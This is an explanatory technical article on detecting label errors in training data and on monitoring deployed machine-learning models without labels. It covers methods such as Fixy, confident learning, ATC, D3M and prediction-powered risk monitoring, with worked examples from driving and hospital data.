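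Developers can also use a benchmark of labelled video to measure an assertion's recall, the share of known errors it flags, which can't be calculated from the flags alone. The measured recall applies only to similar data, so developers can't use recall measured on summer video to estimate how many snow-covered cars the assertion will miss. They can use flags from live data to choose which recordings to label next.

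## Can checks be learned from data instead of written by hand?

Checks can be partly learned from data. Software can learn from existing labels what size and speed are normal for a truck, so developers don't have to describe every type of error themselves. But mistakes in those labels can carry over to the check, and a mistake that is common enough will look normal.

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) describe the trouble they had with hand-written assertions at a large developer of autonomous vehicles. The developer sends short recordings, called scenes, to outside companies for labelling. Its own experts then audit the labels, but checking all of them would cost too much, so the experts need a list that ranks the most likely mistakes first.

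Hand-written assertions did not provide a good list of likely errors. Someone had to write a program for each type of error, and many people who check labels have little coding experience. It was also hard to choose severity scores so that a higher score meant an error was more likely. The assertions also did not use the large stock of labels and several trained models that the developer already had.

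### Ranking tracks by how plausible they are

The researchers' answer was a small programming language called Learned Observation Assertions and a system, Fixy, that runs it. Fixy works on three-dimensional boxes drawn by people or by a lidar detector. To find objects that people forgot to label, it takes four steps:

1. It links boxes that belong together. If a person's box and the detector's box in the same frame overlap by more than half, Fixy treats them as one object. It then links the object's boxes from frame to frame into a track.
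2. It computes features of each track, such as the volume of a box (width × height × length) and the speed at which the box's centre moves. The developer writes a function for each feature, and none of those in the study took more than five lines.
3. It computes the same features on existing labels and fits a curve to each one, which is high at common values and low at rare ones. For a car's speed, the curve would be much higher at 30 mph than at 300 mph.
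4. It reads the likelihood of each feature from these curves, combines them into a score and ranks the tracks.

For a track with n feature values whose likelihoods are p₁, …, pₙ, the score is

score = (1/n) × (ln f(p₁) + … + ln f(pₙ)),

where f is a function chosen for the type of error. When Fixy looks for missing labels, f leaves the likelihoods unchanged unless a person has labelled the object, in which case it sets them to 0 and the track drops out of the ranking.

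In the researchers' example, the detector finds a truck in two successive frames, but no person has labelled it. The boxes have volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39. The truck moves at 2 metres per second, with a likelihood of 0.21. The score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = (−0.994 − 0.942 − 1.561)/3 = −1.17.

Dividing by 3 lets Fixy compare long tracks with short ones. The score is useful only for ranking the track against others. If the second box had instead shrunk to a volume with a likelihood of 0.02, the score would be −2.16 and the track would rank lower.

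The more plausible track is the more suspicious one because a steady, truck-sized object that the detector finds and nobody has labelled is probably a real truck. If a box changes size from one frame to the next, the detector has probably made a mistake.

To look for the detector's mistakes instead, the developer sets f(p) = 1 − p, which reverses the preference. The steady truck then scores −0.40 and the shrinking one −0.24, so the shrinking one comes first.

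### Results on driving data

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and 13 of the developer's own. They compared it with a hand-written consistency assertion from the 2020 paper on model assertions, ordering the assertion's flags both at random and by the detector's confidence. They checked the ten highest-ranked suspected missing objects by hand.

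| Method | Precision, Lyft data | Precision, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| Hand-written, ordered by confidence | 39% | 71% |
| Hand-written, in random order | 32% | 49% |

On the internal data, Fixy was only five points better than the hand-written check ordered by confidence. The detector for those scenes was trained on audited labels, which the researchers say made its confidence scores more reliable. A team with clean labels and a good detector may therefore gain little from learned distributions.

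The Lyft figures include only the 32 of 46 scenes in which the researchers found missing labels. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which scenes those were. If the other 14 had no missing labels and Fixy still proposed ten candidates for each, its precision over all 46 would be about 48%. The internal figures likewise come from recordings that had failed an audit.

To measure recall, the researchers searched one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabeled objects. Fixy had ranked 18 of them in the top ten for their class, a recall of 75%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 88%, and a single scene may not be typical. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the vehicle. People had missed it in the developer's first audit, probably because other traffic hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

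Fixy also found detector errors that hand-written checks had missed. On five Lyft scenes, the researchers first removed every error caught by the flicker, appear and multibox assertions. Of the ten highest-ranked remaining candidates in each scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling, which selects outputs whose confidence is close to a threshold. Some of the errors Fixy found had confidence scores as high as 95%. One error involved a truck whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed implausibly. The truck was never missing from a frame, so the flicker check could not flag it.

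### Assumptions behind the ranking

Adding the log-likelihoods is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, which gives the correct joint likelihood only if the features are independent, and they often aren't. A truck has nearly the same volume in two successive frames, so the second volume in the example adds little new evidence but counts as much as the speed. Fixy can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values, such as a heavy truck that turns as sharply as a small car. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that more sophisticated models might improve on it.

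The existing labels must also be mostly right. A few random mistakes barely change a fitted curve, but labelling mistakes often share a cause. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of six companies and four research institutes, identified 18 types of labelling error that recur in driving data. Their causes include ambiguous instructions and badly synchronised sensors, which can affect thousands of labels in the same way.

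*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in the KITTI driving recordings involve small objects. If people often leave out small objects, few of the labels will be small boxes, and a curve fitted to those labels will give small boxes a low likelihood. Fixy would then rank a missing small object near the bottom of its list, even though people miss those most often.

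Finally, Fixy needs a detector's output to compare with the labels. If a labeler and the detector both miss a cyclist, Fixy has no track to rank. This is more likely when the detector was trained on labels from the same group of labelers.

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) deliberately introduced three types of error into labelled images and trained a network to recognise them. The network outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real errors, but researchers must still decide which types of error to simulate.

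### Confident learning and frequent errors

Confident learning is a widely used way to find wrong labels in classification data. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find the suspicious labels in their study of ten benchmarks. The method trains a model on one part of the data, then uses it to predict the probability of every class for each example in another part. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labeled with it. If an example's probability for a class other than its label is above that class's average, the method counts the label as probably wrong.

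Suppose pages labelled "memo" receive an average probability of 0.70 for that class. A page labelled "letter" receives 0.85 for "memo", so confident learning counts it as a memo mislabelled as a letter. But if many memos in the training data are labelled "letter", the model learns to classify memos as letters. It might then give this page 0.80 for "letter" and 0.15 for "memo", and the method would accept the wrong label.

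*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found this problem in a standard benchmark for classifying documents. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release did not include definitions of the categories, so the researchers wrote them. Seven undergraduate volunteers then inspected every page over about two years.

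They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories. Of all pages, 3.8% belonged in a different category and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The errors were also systematic. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 3,253 were memos.

The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the benchmark's test labels, so it must agree with most of the wrong ones too. A method that looks for disagreement between the model and the labels would miss most of those errors.

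Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models and compared the results with the human review. In the review, 11.8% of the labels were wrong, counting those the reviewers were unsure about. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. Between 40% and 57% of its flags were correct. The most accurate model found the fewest wrong labels. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose predicted category differs from its label, found 23.5% to 38.4% of them with similar precision.

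The human review is imperfect. Reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement, and the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear. Disputed cases may explain some of the misses, but probably not most. Duplicates may also contribute, since about 35% of the test pages have a copy or near copy in the training data, and that copy may have the same wrong label.

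Confident learning can miss many label errors even when they are rare and random. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) changed 5% of the labels at random in a set of chest X-rays. With one network, confident learning found 42% of the wrong labels, and 94% of its flags were correct. With another, it found only 17%. Their own method compares features from inside the network and flags an image if they fit the other class at least twice as well as the labelled one. With the same two networks, it found 85% and 80% of the wrong labels, and 84% and 79% of its flags were correct. However, it handles only two classes at a time, and on a set of 546 breast images it found less than 8% of the wrong labels.

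A team that only wants to know how many labels are wrong may do better by checking a random sample by hand. In earlier work, Larson and other researchers had checked 1,000 RVL-CDIP training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, leaving aside pages that fitted several categories. The full review found 9.0%. The sample estimate was much closer than the one from confident learning on the test pages, but sampling couldn't identify which of the unchecked labels to correct.

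### Using gradients instead of predictions

A different signal may remain after a model has learned the wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for it in the gradient, a list of numbers that training uses to adjust the model's parameters. Each number shows how a small change in one parameter would affect the model's error on one example.

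Once a model has learned a wrong label, the gradient for that example becomes very small, but the relative sizes of its entries can stay the same. Suppose a network has four parameters and the gradient for one image is (3, −1, 0, 0). Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which the researchers call the gradient allocation. If training shrinks the gradient to (0.03, −0.01, 0, 0), the allocation is unchanged.

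The method, called a label-swap audit, averages the allocations of all examples with the same label. An image of a cat labelled "dog" produces an allocation typical of neither class, because the image activates the parts of the network that respond to cats while the label produces the error signal for dogs. The audit finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, then recalculates the allocation with that label. If the new label fits better than the old one, the audit flags the example and proposes the new label.

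Li and colleagues compared this with confident learning on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). In the table, "random" means they changed labels to any class. "Similar class" means they changed 40% of the labels in the affected classes to one related class, such as truck to automobile. Human errors are mistakes made by real annotators. The recall figures are calculated from the published precision and the share of examples flagged.

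| Type of error | Labels wrong | Confident learning: precision | Recall | Label-swap: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, human | 39% | 93% | 81% | 97% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, human | 41% | 84% | 70% | 96% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, similar class | 20% | 77% | 67% | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | 40% | 56% | 67% | 95% | 64% |

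Confident learning finds more of the human errors, but the label-swap audit is more precise throughout, by the widest margin when the errors are systematic, as with RVL-CDIP's letters and memos. The audit needs only the finished model and takes less than half a minute for 5,000 images, whereas confident learning required training four more models.

The method may still do poorly on documents. On text, its average AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones was only 0.72, and in most tests it flagged at most 12% of the labels, though about 40% were wrong. About half of the bad labels in RVL-CDIP are on pages that fit no category, so changing the label to another category would not correct them. The results come from a preliminary paper by the method's developers, who did not test it on RVL-CDIP or object detectors.

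### Deriving checks from the model itself

Some researchers derive checks on a model's predictions from its parameters. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) adapts a method that Edsger Dijkstra devised for ordinary programs. The method starts from a condition that the result must satisfy and works backwards to the weakest condition on the input that guarantees it. For example, if a program doubles x and adds 1, and the result must be at most 7, then x must be at most 3. This condition on the input is called the weakest precondition because it rules out no input that would give an acceptable result.

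The DeepInfer system starts from a range for the network's output and works backwards through each layer until it has a condition for every input feature. One example in the DeepInfer paper is a network that predicts diabetes from eight features of a patient and is right 77% of the time. DeepInfer would produce a condition for each feature.

Unlike Dijkstra's method, DeepInfer can't guarantee the result. Layers differ in size and can't simply be run in reverse, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation. A patient whose data violate a condition may still receive a correct prediction. DeepInfer therefore counts the violations, compares the count with the average on a validation set, and classifies the prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

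The researchers tested DeepInfer on 29 networks and four datasets. For the more accurate networks, it had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, which together imply a precision of roughly 0.74. An earlier system, SelfChecker, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52. DeepInfer took 0.22 seconds on average to check a whole test set. But its conditions come from the same parameters as the predictions, so if the network learned a false pattern from bad labels, the conditions may reflect that pattern too.

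Another approach is to learn rules from a model's past mistakes. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes rules of the form "if any of these conditions holds and the model predicts this class, the prediction is wrong". People propose the conditions, which can be about the surroundings, the sensor or the model, and an algorithm learns from data which ones to use. Rejecting flagged predictions also removes some correct ones, so one version of the algorithm looks for the most precise rules that keep this loss below a set limit.

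*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need people to propose conditions for an object detector. Each detection comes with an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The method measures the embedding's distance from stored examples of every class, and a classifier uses these distances to estimate the probability that the detection is wrong. The method then sets a separate threshold for each detector and class, and a rule fires when the probability exceeds it.

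To train that classifier, the method compares the detector's boxes with the labels in its training data and counts a box as an error if it matches no labelled object of the same class. If a labeller overlooked a car that the detector found, the method records a correct detection as a mistake, and the resulting rule may flag correct detections of similar cars on the road. Developers could reduce this risk by first using a system such as Fixy to look for missing labels.

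## Can failures be detected when no labels arrive?

Monitoring software can detect some failures without labels, but only if its developers assume something about how the data have changed. Label-free monitoring means judging a deployed model's performance from its inputs and outputs, without the correct answers. Hospitals and companies want it because labels often arrive late or not at all. If a model predicts whether patients will die within 14 days, it may make two weeks of bad predictions before anyone can check the first one.

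Developers use label-free monitoring for three tasks:

- Flagging a single wrong output, as a model assertion does when a car vanishes for one frame.
- Estimating the model's accuracy on a new batch of data.
- Raising an alarm when performance has fallen since deployment, a change known as deterioration.

A method can do one of these tasks well and be no help with another. For example, an estimate of 80% accuracy does not identify which predictions are wrong. Raising an alarm takes less information than estimating accuracy, because it requires evidence only that accuracy fell, not of how much.

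### Two hospitals with the same data

A simple example is a model that classifies a patient as ill whenever a blood test is positive. Its developers tried it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. The test was positive for 450 of the 500 ill patients and 100 of the 500 healthy ones, so the model was right for 850 patients, or 85%.

Two hospitals, North and South, then each use the model on 1,000 new patients. In both hospitals 270 tests are positive.

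| | Development data | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 550 | 270 | 270 |
| Positive and ill | 450 | 221 | 90 |
| Negative and healthy | 400 | 649 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 81% |

The model's inputs and outputs are the same in both hospitals, so a program that receives nothing else must give both the same accuracy estimate, which will be wrong for at least one. It can't reliably raise an alarm either, because accuracy rose in North and fell in South. The difference matters to patients because 82% of the people the model flags in North are ill, compared with only a third in South.

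Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no single method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of distribution shift. Suppose we know exactly how inputs and labels are jointly distributed in the development data, and how the new inputs are distributed. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these two distributions, together with an assumption about the shift, leave just one possibility for the probability of each label given a new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as solving the original problem.

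North is an example of covariate shift and South of label shift, which are two standard assumptions. In North, the mix of inputs changes, but a patient with a given test result is as likely to be ill as before. In South, the disease is rarer, but ill and healthy patients each test positive as often as before.

If the developers know which kind of shift they have, they can estimate accuracy by importance weighting, which counts each development example more or less heavily according to how common such examples are in the new data. Under covariate shift the weight is p_t(x)/p_s(x), which is 0.27/0.55 = 0.49 for positive tests and 0.73/0.45 = 1.62 for negative ones. The development data contain 100 healthy patients with positive tests and 50 ill patients with negative tests. The weighted number of errors is

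100 × 0.49 + 50 × 1.62 = 130 out of 1,000, or 13%,

which gives the correct accuracy for North, 87%.

Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead. If β is the share of new patients who are ill, then 0.9β + 0.2(1 − β) = 0.27, so β is 0.1. Ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted number of errors is 50 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.8 = 190, which gives the correct 81% for South. If South's staff used North's weights, they would think the model had improved.

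Choosing between the two requires information from outside the data. A doctor in South might know, for example, that the hospital has started screening people without symptoms, which would make the disease rarer among those tested.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest label-free monitors use the model's own confidence. A classifier usually uses a function called softmax to convert its internal scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence on a batch of inputs is therefore an estimate of its accuracy on that batch.

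Many networks are poorly calibrated after training. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's internal scores by a constant before applying softmax. They choose the constant using labelled data, so the correction holds for similar data. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy on new data assumes that the model is still calibrated there, and Garg and colleagues report that this is seldom true. On one set of satellite images, average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 33.5 percentage points without temperature scaling and by 12.8 points with it.

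Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs from the training data. Some detectors treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Others train several networks and measure the uncertainty of their combined predictions, or measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for instance, is the distance to each class minus the distance to the training data as a whole, which reduces the influence of features unrelated to the class.

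Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs help to find wrong outputs if the model fails mostly on those inputs. But an object detector may correctly recognise a car under an unusual streetlight, which makes the warning a false alarm. A model may also miss a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray without a drain, and the scores may give no warning because the image looks ordinary.

### Average thresholded confidence

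Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate accuracy that doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated on the new data. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the scores only to sort outputs into those above a threshold and those below it. Write s(x) for the score on input x. The developer chooses the threshold t on labelled validation data so that

share of validation inputs with s(x) < t = error rate on the validation data.

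The estimate for the new data is then

estimated error rate = share of new inputs with s(x) < t.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 validation images, and 100 of the images have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, because the number of images below it equals the number of errors. If 180 of 1,000 new images fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The 180 images may not be the ones the model got wrong, because some correct outputs have low scores and some wrong ones have high scores. The estimate is exact if these two groups are the same size, because the mistakes then cancel out. The developer chooses t so that the groups are the same size on the validation data, and ATC relies on them staying equal on the new data. If the model starts to make more high-confidence errors, of the kind that model assertions sometimes catch, ATC will count them as correct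 and overestimate accuracy.

The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy, which is the sum of p ln p over all class probabilities p. Negative entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. In the table, ATC uses negative entropy, and importance weighting uses the model's confidence as the input.

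| New data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three on all of these data, but it did much worse when a class contained kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. An average error of 18 points means that true accuracy could be 62% when the estimate is 80%. New kinds of case are common in high-stakes use. For example, a hospital may admit patients with a form of a disease that was absent from the training data.

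Labelled data from earlier shifts may help correct such errors. Garg and colleagues tested this on a related estimator, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy. They fitted the correction on familiar kinds of living things and applied it to new kinds. This reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, still higher than ATC's 10.2 without any correction.

They also analysed a simplified classifier with two features. The first always indicates the true class, and the second only tends to accompany it, as a chest drain accompanies a collapsed lung. If only the frequency of the second feature changes in the new data, ATC estimates accuracy correctly. If the new data lack the clearest cases, those with the most extreme values of the first feature, ATC overestimates accuracy.

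### Drift tests

A drift test compares a batch of new inputs or outputs with old ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. A classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier beats chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the distribution has changed. Black box shift detection compares the deployed model's outputs on old and new data instead.

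Developers who use a drift test as an alarm for deterioration assume that harmful changes are visible in the inputs or outputs and that visible changes are harmful. Either assumption can be false. The share of positive blood tests fell from 55% to 27% in both North and South, so a drift test would fire in both. The alarm would be correct in South but false in North, where accuracy had improved. At a third hospital, 550 tests in 1,000 might still be positive, but only 300 of those patients might be ill. The model would be performing much worse, but no drift test would fire.

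A test with enough data will detect even a tiny difference, so larger samples make false alarms on harmless changes more likely. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers rely on drift measures in place of measured performance, although the two are only weakly correlated.

### Disagreement between models

Some monitors compare the predictions of several models to tell harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. The simplest version trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues showed that equally accurate models can rely on different features, so the two networks may diverge when the data change.

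The method assumes that when one model is wrong, the other often gives a different answer. If both learned the same mistake, they agree and the method underestimates the error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, its estimate was off by 6.2 points on the natural changes to ImageNet and by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews. On the reviews, an estimate based on average confidence was off by only 2.4 points. Both review models started from the same pretrained language model, which may have given them similar errors.

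Detectron, a later method, fine-tunes networks to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs while still agreeing with it on the training data. It raises an alarm if the networks can disagree more on the new inputs than on held-out old ones, because this means the training data leave the correct answers for the new inputs more uncertain. Detectron needs the training data and must train networks for each check, which is awkward for a hospital whose training data are private patient records.

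Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring) to avoid both requirements. They presented it in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

### How D3M raises an alarm

D3M replaces the last layer of a network with a Bayesian one. An ordinary last layer produces one fixed score for each class. The Bayesian layer produces an average and a spread for each score, from which D3M can draw many slightly different sets of scores. Each draw acts as an alternative predictor that is also plausible given the training data. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability across the draws.

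Before deployment, D3M measures how much the predictors disagree on familiar data:

1. It draws a set of m inputs at random from held-out data. It doesn't need their labels.
2. For each input, it records the deployed model's prediction ȳ.
3. It draws K alternative predictors. For each one, it converts the scores into probabilities and picks a class ŷ for every input at random according to those probabilities.
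4. For each predictor k, it calculates the disagreement rate, which is the number of inputs with ŷ ≠ ȳ divided by m.
5. It keeps the largest of the K rates, called the maximum disagreement rate φ.

D3M repeats this process many times with new random sets and stores the values of φ as a reference. After deployment, it collects m new inputs and calculates their maximum disagreement rate in the same way. It raises an alarm if this rate is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the reference values, which for α = 0.10 is the value that only the highest 10% exceed.

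Suppose m is 50, and in 90% of the reference sets the predictor that disagrees most with the model does so on at most 7 inputs. The quantile is then 7/50, or 14%. If the predictor that disagrees most on 50 new inputs does so on 10 of them, the rate is 20%, which is above the quantile, so D3M raises an alarm.

Step 3 chooses the class randomly because the draws differ only in the last layer and would otherwise nearly always agree. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. It needs careful tuning because too high a value can make D3M raise an alarm on every batch, including harmless ones.

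D3M assumes that the correct label for a given input doesn't change. Under this assumption, Nguyen and colleagues proved that a rise in the disagreement rate of at least 2(κ + ε) implies deterioration. Here ε is the error rate the predictors are allowed on the old data, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by at least 30 percentage points. If κ is above 0.5, the required rise is more than 100 points, which is impossible. For large shifts, the evidence that D3M works therefore comes from experiments.

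The proofs also show that D3M can fail no matter how much data it has. If the deployed model is poorly trained, many alternative predictors fit the old data about as well as it does, and they already disagree widely on that data. They may disagree no more on the new data, even if the model has deteriorated. The detection rate then drops to roughly the false alarm rate. A more accurate model reduces this risk because fewer alternatives match its performance.

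### Detection rates with 50 samples

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets on which models are known to deteriorate. UCI Heart Disease contains patient records from hospitals in different places. CIFAR-10.1 is the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, which hospitals stain and scan differently. The table gives the share of batches of 50 inputs that set off an alarm at α = 0.10.

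| Method | Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty of an ensemble | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Black box shift detection | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10.1, black box shift detection raised an alarm for 12% of batches, only slightly better than a monitor that raised alarms at random 10% of the time. The new images look much like the old ones, so a drift test can detect little difference in a batch of 50, but the models still disagree about these images.

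The ranking reverses on the Heart Disease dataset, where the classifier two-sample test detected 98% of the shifted batches and D3M detected 69%. A team that chose its monitor based on one dataset could therefore make a poor choice for another.

D3M's results on Heart Disease also varied widely. The standard deviation across ten runs was 0.33, so some runs must have detected nearly every shifted batch and others perhaps a third of them. A hospital would normally train one monitor and wouldn't know which kind it had. The published spreads for the other methods are much smaller on this dataset, at 0.01 to 0.05, but they almost exactly match the sampling error of 100 yes-or-no trials, so they may not measure the same kind of variation.

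On Heart Disease, D3M detected 38% of shifted batches with 10 inputs and 25% with 20. Larger batches should make shifts easier to detect, so the drop is probably noise. On Camelyon17, D3M detected 89% of shifted batches with 10 inputs.

All three datasets contain real deterioration, so a drift test that raises an alarm at any change is counted as correct on them. To find out whether D3M ignores harmless changes, Nguyen and colleagues used records from general internal medicine wards and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later data, half a year at a time. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M, set to α = 0.05, raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods.

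The researchers then created a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and testing it on groups with a growing share of other ages. Performance fell clearly as that share grew, and every method detected the shift, so D3M's only advantage in this hospital test was that it raised fewer false alarms over time. Because the age shift was artificial and large, the test does not show how early D3M would detect a gradual change in a hospital's patients.

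A false alarm rate of 10% applies to each batch. If a hospital checks a new batch every day for a month and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Staff who receive a false alarm every ten days on average may stop responding. A lower α would reduce false alarms, but D3M would also detect fewer failures.

### Adding a small number of labels

A few true labels remove the need for most of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one. A second model supplies substitute labels for both samples, and comparing these with the true labels in the small sample shows how far the substitutes can be trusted.

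The quantity they monitor is the risk, which is the average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, the risk is simply the error rate. Call the loss a proxy loss when it comes from a substitute label. The estimate is

R̂ = η × (average proxy loss on the unlabelled sample) + (average true loss on the labelled sample) − η × (average proxy loss on the labelled sample),

where η is a number that sets how much the estimate relies on the substitutes.

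Suppose a classifier processes 1,600 images, and people label 100 of them chosen at random. On the other 1,500, the classifier disagrees with the second model's labels 180 times, a proxy loss of 12%. On the 100 labelled images, the classifier is wrong 15 times according to people but only 10 times according to the second model. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is

0.12 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.17, or 17%.

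On the images people checked, the loss computed from the second model's labels was five points too low, so the method adds five points to this proxy loss on the rest.

The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the two proxy terms have the same expected value and cancel. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. Suppose it flags 9 of the classifier's 15 errors and one correct output. The standard error is then about 2.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the 100 human labels alone. Without the second model, people would have to label about 170 images to reach the same precision.

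If the second model's labels are useless, η should be 0, which leaves only the human labels. The best value is

η = Cov(u, ũ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ũ)),

where u is the true loss, ũ is the proxy loss, Cov and Var are their covariance and variance, and n and N are the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples. In the example, η comes to about 0.67 and the estimated error rate to 16.3%. The monitor has to calculate η from earlier data, because choosing it on the current sample could bias the estimate.

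The labelled inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the model receives. Hospitals that rely on labels from routine care often fail to meet this condition. With sepsis, for example, data from patients who had a culture would provide little information about patients whose infection nobody suspected.

### A limit on false alarms over the whole deployment

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, or PPRM, makes such an estimate at every time step and averages the estimates since deployment began. It calculates a lower bound L on this running average and an upper bound U on the risk before deployment, and raises an alarm when

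L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase in risk that the operator is willing to tolerate.

The bounds account for repeated checking. If the true running average never exceeds the original risk by more than ε, the chance that PPRM ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. This guarantee is much stronger than a false alarm rate for each batch, and it requires no assumption about how the distribution shifts or how good the second model is. The operator divides δ between the two bounds.

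The averaging makes the alarm slow when a model fails after a long period of good performance. If a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the true running average takes another 1,000 steps to reach the limit with a tolerance of 5 points. An operator who must stop a car or a treatment quickly would need another check.

Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM with one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples per step and set δ to 0.25, which allows a false alarm in one deployment out of four. In a test on small photographs, they gradually added noise until the error rate passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor that used only the human labels. A third monitor used no labels after deployment and raised no alarm during the test.

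That label-free monitor depends on a condition nobody can check without labels. It uses a proxy, such as the model's uncertainty, to flag outputs likely to have a high loss. After deployment, the rate at which the proxy wrongly flags good outputs must not exceed its rate before deployment plus the rate at which it misses bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions that became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with human labels alone raised one at about step 530. The quality of the substitute labels affected the alarm time more. The average alarm came at step 450 when a stronger language model, GPT-4.1, supplied them, and at step 509 when the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B did.

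These gains are modest, and PPRM can be slower than using human labels alone. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate for one step can lie between −η and 1 + η, so the bounds have to allow for this wider range. PPRM is faster only if the second model reduces the random variation enough to compensate.

In separate runs in which the language model did not deteriorate, false alarms stayed below the chosen limit of 15%, as the theory predicts.

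### Separating a changed population from a broken data feed

Engineers sometimes lack current labels but have a record of what went wrong with the data. Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues published in October 2026, uses that record to recreate the new conditions in old data that has known labels.

One example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If the data show that customers are listening less, they may have lost interest, and more of them will cancel. But the data pipeline may instead have failed to match some customers with their listening history and recorded zero for them, in which case their chance of cancelling has not changed. A hospital could have the same problem if the link to its laboratory failed and its system recorded normal values in place of the missing blood results.

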